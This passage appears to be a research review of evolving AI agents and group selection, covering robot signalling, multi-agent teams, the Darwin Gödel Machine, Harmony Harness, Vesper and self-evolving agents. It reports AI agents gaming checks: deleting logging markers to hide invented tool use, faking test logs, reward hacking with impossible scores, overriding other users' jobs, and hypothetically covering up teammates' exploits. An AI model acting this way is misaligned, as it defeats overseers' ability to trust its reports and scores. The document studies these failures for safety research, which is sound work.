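In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) varied relatedness and the level of selection separately. They simulated 100 colonies of ten robots over 500 generations and ran each version 20 times. The robots searched an arena containing food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison.

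The robots could also switch on a blue light with no direct penalty. A light near the food could guide other robots to it, but only eight of the ten could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

Floreano and colleagues tested colonies of ten robots that were either identical or unrelated. They bred the next generation from either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. They compared each combination with colonies whose blue lights were disabled.

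| Colony members | Unit of selection | Effect of having the blue light |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colony | Useful signals, better foraging |
| Identical | Individual | Useful signals, better foraging |
| Unrelated | Colony | Useful signals, better foraging |
| Unrelated | Individual | Deceptive signals, worse foraging |

In all 20 runs with unrelated robots and individual selection, the robots tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of those runs, the other robots still moved towards the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random, so blue light was most common near the food, where robots gathered. Robots that followed the light therefore did well, and a robot could then lure competitors away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as we would expect if the robots were adapting to the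 deception.

Either identical members or colony selection was enough to prevent this kind of deception. But in the runs without lights, unrelated robots under colony selection performed worst, probably because keeping a whole colony preserves its poor controllers along with its good ones. Scoring AI agents as a group could similarly slow the improvement of individual members.

Colony selection also didn't guarantee the best form of cooperation. With identical robots and colony selection, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to signal near the food and averaged about 260 points. The other eight signalled near the poison and averaged 197, and none of them switched to signalling near the food in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signals, or only its response to them, would have disrupted the communication its colony relied on.

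### Whether group selection is really kin selection

Muir's cages held families and Floreano's most cooperative colonies held clones, so relatedness might explain their results just as well as group selection does. Kin selection is the theory that helping can evolve because relatives tend to carry the same genes. Its central formula, Hamilton's rule, predicts that helping will spread if:

r × b > c

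Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to others, and r is their relatedness. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a test with small robots that collected tokens, some too heavy for one robot to push. Groups of related robots evolved to push the heavy tokens together, at a cost to their own scores, while unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones. The results matched Hamilton's rule quantitatively.

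The same rule gives the right answer for the two groups of ten. The cost of cooperating is 0.5 offspring, and the benefit is 2, since each member leaves two more offspring in a group of cooperators than in a group with none. Relatedness is the fraction of the total variation in cooperation that lies between groups, or 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36. Relatedness times benefit is 0.72, which exceeds the cost of 0.5, so cooperators spread. In random groups of ten, relatedness is only about 0.1, so cooperators decline. Multiplying the surplus of 0.22 by the total variance of 0.25 and dividing by the mean fitness of 2.25 gives an increase of 2.4 points, the same as the Price equation.

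Many biologists conclude from this kind of agreement that the two theories describe the same process. In his 2020 paper on the Price equation, Gardner calls them different ways of conceptualizing that process and says the decades-long debate was "largely over nothing". *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* reports that most biologists consider the theories formally equivalent, although a growing number disagree.

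The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2020) is one of those who disagree. In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, he argues that not all group selection is kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. The rule works neatly in the example partly because each extra cooperator adds the same benefit. If a group benefited only once it had nine cooperators, no single value of b would describe every group.

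Other critics accept the algebra but dispute what it explains. Martins and Nomura (2026) reviewed 94 studies in *Beyond formal equivalence* and concluded that translating one model into the other doesn't show that they identify the same causes. Suppose that agents never affect one another, but some groups happen to contain better agents. The term for selection between groups would still be positive, even though belonging to a group made no difference to any agent.

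This last point matters in practice to a developer. A team might win because its members work well together or because one of them is very strong, and a single team score doesn't show which. Moving agents between teams would help to separate the two explanations. The rest of the dispute matters less in practice, since both theories require cooperators to interact mostly with other cooperators, and a developer can control both who is in a team and what is scored.

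### AI agents that evolve in groups

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, call a group of coding agents "the fundamental evolutionary unit". In practice, however, their system shares experience within groups but doesn't select whole groups. It ranks each agent in the archive separately by this score:

performance × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of the four agents most similar to it. An agent with performance 0.5 and novelty 0.16 scores 0.20 and ranks above one with performance 0.6 and novelty 0.09, which scores 0.18. The top two agents become the parents. Each receives a record of both agents' past code changes, along with an attempt at a task that each had failed, and then rewrites its own code. Each child enters the archive separately if it runs and can do basic coding.

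Sharing experience improved performance. Weng and colleagues compared their system with one based on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves agents in isolated branches, and gave both the same number of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 71.0% with sharing and 56.7% without it. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%. The best agent on SWE-bench had drawn on 17 earlier agents with sharing and nine without it.

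They did not measure safety, though they warn that agents may evolve in ways that conflict with human intentions. The closest result comes from a test in which they inserted bugs into an agent's code. Agents paired with a bug-free partner repaired the bugs in an average of 1.4 rounds over five trials, while agents working alone took 5 rounds. A safe partner might help repair an unsafe agent in the same way, but an exploit could also spread between agents this way.

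The selection formula could also favour exploits. An agent that cheats on tasks no other agent can pass would score higher on performance and probably on novelty too, because its list of solved tasks would look unusual. Weng and colleagues didn't report any such case, so this is only an inference from the formula.

Selecting whole teams would also be expensive. Weng and colleagues estimate that a full SWE-bench run with about 60 agents costs roughly $13,000. Dividing those 60 agents into teams of ten would leave only six teams to choose from.

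### Agents with different users

AI agents can harm their groups without any evolutionary pressure to do so. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but shared a resource. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user. The study ran existing models and did not select agents over generations.

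In one environment, four to 16 researchers each had an agent, and all shared one overnight budget for running AI jobs. The budget couldn't cover every job, so the agents had to decide which mattered most. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that could exchange messages completed jobs worth 30% of the best achievable value, while a coordinator reached 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Teams that couldn't exchange messages reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

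Much of this was closer to neglect than to selfishness. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank another user's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Selecting teams by total value could therefore favour agents that override other users, because group scoring discourages only behaviour that lowers the group's score.

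When agents arranged group meals and trips, they also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs. An AI judge identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its decisions against human ones. They also found no proof that these claims caused the teams' poor results.

A change to the software often worked better than appointing a leader. In the meal and trip tasks, an agent could place the order before reading a message with another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages. The request was then met in 73% of Opus 5 reruns, compared with 46% when they changed nothing and 47% when only a lead agent could place the order. Developers may be able to fix some group failures themselves, without waiting for selection to find a solution.

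### Copies of one model with a shared goal

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed the conflict between users. They gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They also did not select teams over generations.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The program therefore showed how the agents had weighed safety against cost.

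Teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a test of one agent, or of a team on one task, is a poor guide to how a team will behave on a different task.

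Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they found a problem, they were also less likely to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

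This may overstate the effect, because the AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run. However, it had to quote evidence for every label. The same three behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for overall safety, with authority to change anyone's code.

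These teams resemble colonies of clones. Their members were copies of one model and shared a goal, so theories of kin and group selection would predict little conflict between them. The teams failed because no agent was looking after the whole system. Group selection could help if some teams organize themselves better than others and the score measures safety. If the score mostly measured cost, selection would favour the teams that treated the fewest patients.

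### When members cover for one another

Muir could count dead hens, and Floreano's simulator recorded how long each robot spent at the food, so no group could look better than it was. AI evaluators can often be fooled. When they score agents as a group, and one member uses an exploit that raises the team's score, every member may benefit from keeping the exploit hidden. This is an inference from how selection works, not an experimental finding.

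Suppose that an exploit raises a team's score by 30%, and that the evaluator discovers the exploit and rejects the team only if at least one of the team's five members reports it. The evaluator must then catch about 23% of exploiting teams to stop the exploit from spreading, according to the formula from the theory section. If each member independently has a 10% chance of reporting, the evaluator catches the team 41% of the time. The team's expected fitness is 0.59 × 1.3, or about 0.77, and the exploit dies out. If each member's chance of reporting is only 2%, the evaluator catches the team about 10% of the time, its expected fitness is about 1.18, and the exploit spreads. The threshold is about a 5% chance of reporting per member.

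Among teams that use the exploit, those that report less leave more descendants. Honest teams have nothing to report, so selection doesn't maintain their willingness to report, which could decline through random changes before an exploit appears. Under individual scoring, an agent that exposes a competitor's exploit stays in the population and has one fewer competitor, whereas under group scoring it would be eliminated along with the team it exposed.

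The same reasoning applies to the safety lead that Srinivasan and colleagues found effective. In the sepsis task, catching more cases meant spending more money. If selection rewarded low costs and measured safety badly, teams with an ineffective safety lead could outcompete teams with an effective one. A developer could avoid this by making the inspector independent of the team and selecting it for its accuracy. Paying teams a bonus for reporting exploits might also help, but a large enough bonus would reward teams for creating exploits to report.

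Covering up may evolve slowly or not at all. Models trained to be honest may keep reporting problems even when this puts them at a disadvantage, and current evolutionary runs may be too short to change that. Some teams may also score well by doing honest work and so have nothing to hide.

Researchers could test this directly by evolving teams of agents on tasks with a known exploit that members can see and report. They would score some populations individually and others by team, keeping the models, the number of evaluations and the punishment for a reported exploit the same. In each generation, they would measure how often agents harm teammates, use the exploit and report it, and would use held-out tests to check whether the teams really solve their tasks. They would also need to place evolved agents in new teams where another member uses the exploit, because an agent with nothing to report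 looks the same as one that keeps quiet. If team scoring leads to covering up, harm between teammates should fall, and reporting should fall faster than it does under individual scoring. If reporting holds steady, team scoring does not lead to covering up, at least for those models and that number of generations.

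## Experiments that evolved AI agents and programs under safety checks

A few research groups have evolved single AI agents or programs while checking them for cheating or unsafe code. Most were trying to improve performance rather than study safety, and their runs were short. But these experiments used a language model to make the mutations, so they are closer to self-improving AI than experiments with Avida or knapsack problems.

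Some agents bypassed a check within a few edits, and most gains in measured security disappeared on new tasks. The system with the best results scored security separately and prevented agents from accessing its grader, although its other features probably explain much of its success.

### Parent selection in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent and runs rounds like those of Hyperagents, without ever changing the agent's language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of coding tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which Weng and colleagues later used. The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%, and 30.7% of the Polyglot tasks, up from 14.2%.

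The system discards only agents that no longer run or can no longer edit code, which was about half of them on SWE-bench. Every other agent stays in the archive and keeps some chance of becoming a parent, however low its score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the formula for the very similar rule in Hyperagents:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 ÷ (1 + working children)

Here m is the average score of the three best agents, and an agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive.

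Suppose the three best agents all score 0.5. One of them with no children has a weight of 0.5, while one with four working children has a weight of only 0.10. If a cheating agent with no children also scored 0.5, a penalty of 0.2 would cut its weight from 0.5 to about 0.12. It would still be slightly more likely to be the next parent than the leading agent with four children.

Even a penalty that cuts an agent's score to zero leaves the agent with a weight of about 0.007. If the weights in the archive add up to 3, the agent has about a 20% chance of becoming a parent at least once in 100 rounds. A developer can end a lineage in a system like this only by removing it from the archive.

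The low-scoring agents are useful, though. On the tasks used in the search, the final scores were 50% on SWE-bench and 38% on Polyglot under the normal rule for choosing parents, but 39.7% and 30% when Zhang, Hu and colleagues always chose the best agent as the parent. Without an archive, the scores were 23% and 14%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent also scored worse than their own parents.

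These weak ancestors resemble the illegal "bridges" that stochastic ranking keeps, and are some evidence that stepping stones still matter when a language model makes the changes. But their only flaw was that they were worse at coding, so the result doesn't show that keeping known cheats would help.

### An agent that removed the evidence

The agents on SWE-bench ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one example, it described six passing unit tests that it had never run. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, reports in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake logs then became part of the agent's context, and the agent later acted as if its code had passed the tests.

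Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to evolve agents that did not invent tool use. They ran 150 rounds and scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code added special markers to a log. A separate function, hidden from the agents, looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned one point per task for showing no invented tool use, and a second if the model had also used tools in every call. The final score, out of 2, was the average over the three tasks.

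One agent reached a score of 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage first improved the logging of tool use, then tried several fixes, such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, without solving the problem. It had stopped logging the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer detect invented tool use. A comment in the new code described the edit as a switch to a structured format, and it would have looked like routine tidying to a reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for.

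The agent that cheated had the highest score in the archive. The researchers discovered the cheating because the system records every code change along each lineage. Sakana AI reports that many agents found real solutions and that "in some cases" agents removed the markers, but it gives no counts.

The researchers had hidden the checking function, but the agents could still edit the code that produced its evidence. A log kept outside the agent, by the program that runs the tools, would have closed this loophole. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw more hacking when they left the checking functions visible, though they don't report a rate. Hiding a check therefore seems to reduce hacking but not prevent it.

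Agents in this run were selected only on a score that measured a kind of honesty, and they still hacked it. A developer who adds a safety score to an evolving system should expect agents to evolve ways to exploit its weaknesses, just as they do with a performance score.

### What Hyperagents adds

Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure that decides what to improve next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote this procedure and agents could not change it. Parent selection and evaluation stay fixed in the main Hyperagents experiments, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to let agents modify parent selection.

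The agents used this freedom to build tools for later rounds. Some wrote a performance tracker that compared scores across generations, and some kept a memory of what had worked and why.

These improvements carried over to new work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, and used them to produce agents that grade solutions to mathematics problems. Over 50 rounds, the median test score rose by 0.63 when they transferred the whole agents, by 0.62 when they transferred only the part that proposes improvements, and by 0.10 when they transferred only the part that does the tasks. A habit in the improvement procedure can therefore affect tasks it was not selected for. Presumably this applies to bad habits too, such as looking for weaknesses in a grader, but the experiment tested only performance.

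Most of the gains seem to be real. On Polyglot, the median score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the training tasks and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks that the agents had not seen. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that keeping test tasks away from the agents doesn't stop them from gaming the training score. A held-out test can expose a cheating agent at the end of a run, but if the test plays no part in parent selection, that agent may already have many descendants.

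### Rejecting hacked programs

Vesper, the system introduced in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, uses a second agent to reject suspected hacks. Its main agents write programs that place 26 circles without overlap in a square with sides of length 1, and the score is the sum of the circles' radii. AlphaEvolve had scored 2.6358.

The experiment compared two OpenAI models, with and without the second agent as a filter, and with and without a database where agents could look up earlier attempts. Each setting had two runs with a budget of 40 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the table gives the better result.

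| Model | Database of attempts | Candidates flagged by the filter | Best valid score with the filter | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The filter flagged many programs by the stronger model and none by the weaker one. The weaker model's smaller number of programs can't explain the difference. It produced an average of 87 programs in one of its settings. If 7.8% of those had been hacks that the filter could recognize, the chance of finding none would have been below 0.1%.

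The weaker model also served as the filter, so it might have overlooked its own hacks. However, its runs without the filter produced no impossible scores, so it at least doesn't seem to have used the most blatant exploits. The stronger model's unfiltered runs produced scores above ten billion. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence that more capable models generally hack more.

The filter did not improve the best valid result. The paper's text states that the filter helped the stronger model, but its table shows the same score with and without the filter when the database was not used, and a lower score with the filter when it was. The filter also used part of the budget, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with the filter on.

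Surprisingly, scores above ten billion didn't ruin the unfiltered search. Vesper selects parents by rank, which limits the advantage of an enormous score. If the number of descendants had been proportional to the score instead, a filter would have had to catch all but about one in four billion of these hacks to stop them from spreading. Vesper divides the programs into five groups of at most five, and picks a parent from the top fifth of a group 70% of the time and from the rest 30%. One hack at the top of a group would therefore supply most of that group's parents, but not all. The best valid programs may have come from the other parents, or from before the hacks took over.

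To report the best valid score in the unfiltered runs, the researchers excluded every score above 3. This crude cutoff did at least as well as the filter because the hacks were so obvious. An exploit that added 0.001 to the score would be more worrying, because it would pass the cutoff, beat AlphaEvolve's result and look like a discovery. The second agent might catch it by reading the code, but the experiment didn't measure how many hacks that agent missed or how many valid programs it rejected.

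The flagged share was twice as high when agents could look up earlier attempts. A shared record might help exploits spread, just as sharing experience spread useful techniques in Weng and colleagues' work, but two runs per setting are too few to tell.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

Harmony Harness protects its grader more thoroughly than the Darwin Gödel Machine protected its markers. Yu and colleagues let the model rewrite any part of the agent's harness, but the system copies the tests, task definitions and scoring code before each edit and restores them afterwards, so changes to these files can't affect the evaluation. Each evaluation runs in an isolated container that has no network access and never contains the held-out tasks.

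The agents also write tests for their own harness and can edit those tests later. The easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it, so the system checks that every named test condition in the parent still exists in the child. If a child fails this or another basic check, the model gets one chance to repair it. If the child fails again, the system rejects it and restores the parent.

These protections prevent tampering, but they didn't prevent the perfect but misleading score described earlier, which occurred when the model could read the grader's raw output. Yu and colleagues don't report a held-out score for that variant. They attribute the misleading score to the rule that decided which children to accept, because it relied on scores from the same tasks that the model was trying to improve on.

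That explanation seems incomplete. The standard version of Harmony Harness also accepts children based on those tasks. And the variant's rule required only that function not get worse, so it didn't directly reward security, yet security still reached 100%. The model's access to the raw output seems a more likely cause, which would fit with agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine hacking more when they could see the checks. But the variant changed both the rule and the access, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

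### Gains that disappeared on new tasks

The main experiment with Harmony Harness used SecRepoBench, a set of tasks in which an agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Unit tests check whether the code works, and a known attack checks whether it is secure. Yu and colleagues evolved harnesses on 30 tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks with familiar types of bug and 30 with unfamiliar types.

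They compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which they gave a single score combining function and security. They also tested Meta-Harness, an earlier system that rewrites the whole harness in each round, with three different goals. The table gives average percentages over three runs. One task is worth 3.3 points.

| Method | Secure, search tasks | Secure, familiar bugs | Secure, unfamiliar bugs | Secure and working, search tasks | Secure and working, familiar bugs | Secure and working, unfamiliar bugs |
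|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 56.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Meta-Harness, function only | 60.0 | 60.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Meta-Harness, both | 73.3 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, combined score | 76.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Harmony Harness | 93.3 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

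The Darwin Gödel Machine raised security by 20 points on the 30 search tasks but not at all on either set of new tasks. It seems to have overfitted to the search tasks. Several of its agents had hard-coded assumptions about them, including one that treated every bug as the same kind of faulty memory read and repaired every bug the same way. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to the change in bug types, but the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing even on familiar types.

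As in SpecBench, selection could not separate general improvements from those that worked only on the tests, so the latter do not necessarily involve deliberate deception.

Harmony Harness, the most successful system, improved security by 36.6 points, but only 20 of those points (55%) carried over to unfamiliar bugs. On BaxBench, a second benchmark in which agents write complete server programs, 10.7 of 21.4 points carried over.

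Its harnesses also worked on the other benchmark without further evolution. A harness evolved on SecRepoBench produced secure, working code on 57.1% of the BaxBench tasks, compared with 42.9% for the original harness. A harness evolved on BaxBench did so on 70.0% of the SecRepoBench tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original. Meta-Harness did worse than the original in both tests.

The agent's design made a large difference, apart from the rule that decided which children to keep. Harmony Harness stores general mechanisms separately from benchmark-specific ones and plans a different sequence of steps for each task. On the two sets of new SecRepoBench tasks, the original harness averaged 43.3% secure, working code. Rewriting the harness as a single block lowered the average to 35.0%, while evolving the parts separately raised it to 58.3%, and also planning each task raised it to 76.7%.

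### Penalties, minimums and separate objectives on the same tasks

Yu and colleagues also compared several selection rules while keeping the rest of Harmony Harness the same. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the comparisons in constrained optimization.

A weighted sum works much like a penalty, and a hard minimum works like rejecting any child below a set security level. Another rule alternates between the two goals each generation. The last row of the table shows Harmony Harness's own rule.

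| Selection rule | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Function only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Hard minimum for security | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Alternating goals | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Separate objectives | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The hard minimum did little for security. Security above the minimum did not improve a child's rank, so with a minimum of 60%, a child with 70% function and 60% security would rank above one with 69% function and 90% security. A hard limit works for a knapsack problem, where a load lighter than the limit has no added benefit. But many safety properties are worth improving at any level, so a minimum is a poor target for them.

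Selecting for security alone also did worse than selecting for the weighted sum, even on security. It made the code secure on more tasks than before, but often on tasks where the code didn't work, so the share of code that was both secure and working stayed at 46.7%.

Keeping the objectives separate gave the best results on the 30 search tasks. It beat the weighted sum by 20 points on security, but by only 6.7 points, or two tasks, on secure code that also works. Yu and colleagues warn that reward hacking also produces high scores on search tasks, and they base their main claims on held-out tasks. This comparison has no held-out results, so it can't show which rule produces security that carries over to new tasks.

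The evidence for repair is weaker still. Yu and colleagues tested Harmony Harness on six tasks, with and without its step for generalizing test-specific mechanisms. The best harness solved one more task with the step than without it, whether or not the system planned each task separately. These were also search tasks, but Yu and colleagues say the step's direct benefit should appear on new tasks.

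These rules penalized code that failed a security test, not cheating itself, so an agent that could pass the test by cheating would have done well under all of them.

### How much the checks catch

Whether rejection can contain an exploit depends on its detection rate, but these experiments rarely measured one.

Harmony Harness has another filter for edits that fit only the search tasks. A language model compares parent and child and estimates the risk of such overfitting from 0 to 1, and the system rejects the child if the risk is above a threshold. Yu and colleagues don't give this model the records of failed tasks because, they argue, almost any edit can look reasonable next to the failure it addresses.

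They also test the judge on five real agents and 15 altered copies of each. Eleven of each agent's copies contain a planted edit that overfits to the search tasks. The obvious edits name a particular task in the code. Subtler ones set the number of retries to whatever worked best on the search tasks, or add a rule of thumb that is true only of the bugs found there. The other four copies contain edits that look suspicious but should work generally, to measure false alarms. The judge rates each copy and each original three times, making 240 ratings.

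For the subtlest edits, the researchers also compare gains on the search tasks with gains on held-out tasks. If an edit raises the search score from 60% to 70% but leaves the held-out score at 50%, the gains differ by ten points, and the researchers count the edit as overfitting.

The paper describes the design of this test but doesn't report any detection or false-alarm rates. The test could have supplied the detection rates that the theory needs, separated by how well each exploit is hidden. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how well the judge would handle exploits that its designers didn't think of.

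EvilGenie found that a language-model judge was very good at recognizing reward hacking in unambiguous cases, and that held-out tests added little. Held-out tasks revealed much more in Harmony Harness, which uses them to decide whether an evolved agent has really improved. EvilGenie instead uses extra test cases to decide whether a particular program cheated, and an honest program can fail those too.

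Unambiguous cases are also the most likely to be overt. The agents in EvilGenie had not evolved under selection by the judge. Ofria's organisms were easy to detect at first but evolved to pass his test, so a detection rate measured before evolution begins could overstate how well detection works afterward.

The AlphaEvolve team found that looking for loopholes in advance also has limits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and in the misleading Harmony Harness run, the researchers found the problem by examining what the agents had done. That worked for a handful of agents but would be much harder for an archive of thousands, and a covert exploit could be difficult to recognize even in the code.

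### Security from one generation to the next

These runs provide little evidence about what happens over many generations. The agent that removed the markers needed two edits, and the Harmony Harness runs with published results for each generation lasted only three or four generations. In one of those runs, which used a version of the system without separate planning for each task, Yu and colleagues tracked security on new tasks over time by testing the best harness from each generation.

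| Harness | Secure, familiar bugs | Secure, unfamiliar bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Best of generation 1 | 80.0 | 56.7 |
| Best of generation 2 | 80.0 | 63.3 |
| Best of generation 3 | 83.3 | 50.0 |

In the third generation, security rose slightly on familiar bugs but fell by 13.3 points on unfamiliar ones. This is consistent with overfitting that began after an initial period of real improvement. But the drop was four tasks out of 30, which could easily be chance.

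None of these experiments switched off its safety check and let evolution continue, so they can't show whether good behaviour would last without the check. Testing this with Vesper would be cheap, at about $390 for a run with the stronger model. Researchers could use the filter to reject hacks for the first half of the budget and only record them for the second half, then measure how quickly the share of hacks rises.

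## Whether safe behaviour is inherited as agents keep adapting

Many agents adapt without any safety checks, unlike the agents in those experiments. They save or train on whatever completed earlier tasks, and nothing in that process rewards them for continuing to refuse harmful requests or solve problems honestly.

In the terms of the Price equation, whether safe behaviour is inherited is a question about transmission, because a trait can fade from one version to the next without any selection against it. Several research groups have measured how quickly safety fades, but most of their experiments followed a single agent accumulating experience, not a population competing over generations. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* would still count many of these agents as self-evolving. Its definition requires only that feedback steers the changes, that they last beyond one session, and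 that the agent makes them without approval at each step, which excludes an agent that simply stores every interaction.

### Four parts of an agent that can change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful behaviour nobody intended. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

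Absolute-Zero is a method in which a language model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model tested became less safe after training this way. In two models trained for 200 steps and tested on harmful requests every ten steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent, a computer-using agent that trains on tasks chosen from its own failures, began to carry out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites. In both the Absolute-Zero and SEAgent experiments, training changed a single model, and no models competed.

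The clearest before-and-after figures are for changes to an agent's memory. A coding agent worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and complied successfully with 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and complied successfully with 20.6%. The model's weights never changed, and again there was only one agent.

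An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases with invented histories, such as one in which customers who received refunds gave good ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the company. The researchers wrote these histories, so the figure doesn't show how often agents would acquire such memories themselves, although simulated conversations gave similar results.

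Agents that built and reused their own tools produced tools with possible vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. When they looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. These figures measure how careless the agents were with tools, but they don't measure whether the agents had become less safe than they were at the start.

Only the workflow experiment involved a search among competing candidates. It used AFlow, which generates different ways of organizing an agent's steps, scores them on tasks and builds on the better ones. Shao and colleagues report misevolution in that experiment, but their results for models and memory show that an agent can become less cautious without such a search.

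### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Agents can become less safe by learning from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents practise on harmless web and household tasks, store what they learned, and retrieve the three most relevant items for each new task. They then gave the agents harmful requests. In all 21 comparisons (seven models on three safety benchmarks), agents with a fixed store of experience carried out more harmful requests than agents without one.

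A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser requests that succeeded when agents updated their memory as they worked.

| Model | Before | With experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
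| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the change. Stored experience describes how to get things done but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of it made agents less safe, even though each item was harmless.

But part of the increase reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, 39% of these cases happened mainly because experience had corrected the format of the agent's output. In those cases, the agent had previously failed to carry out the harmful request because it wrote its commands incorrectly, so it had not necessarily become less cautious.

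Harmful responses increased early and stayed high, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept getting worse. Adding memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the decline in safety, but the agents then also refused harmless requests. As in the memory experiment by Shao and colleagues, one agent accumulated experience and there was no selection among agents.

### Individual drift and imitation

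The agents in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had received training meant to prevent the behaviour they later showed. The title refers to the point at which recent rewards outweigh what a model learned in training. Han and colleagues tested one setting with a single agent and another with a group.

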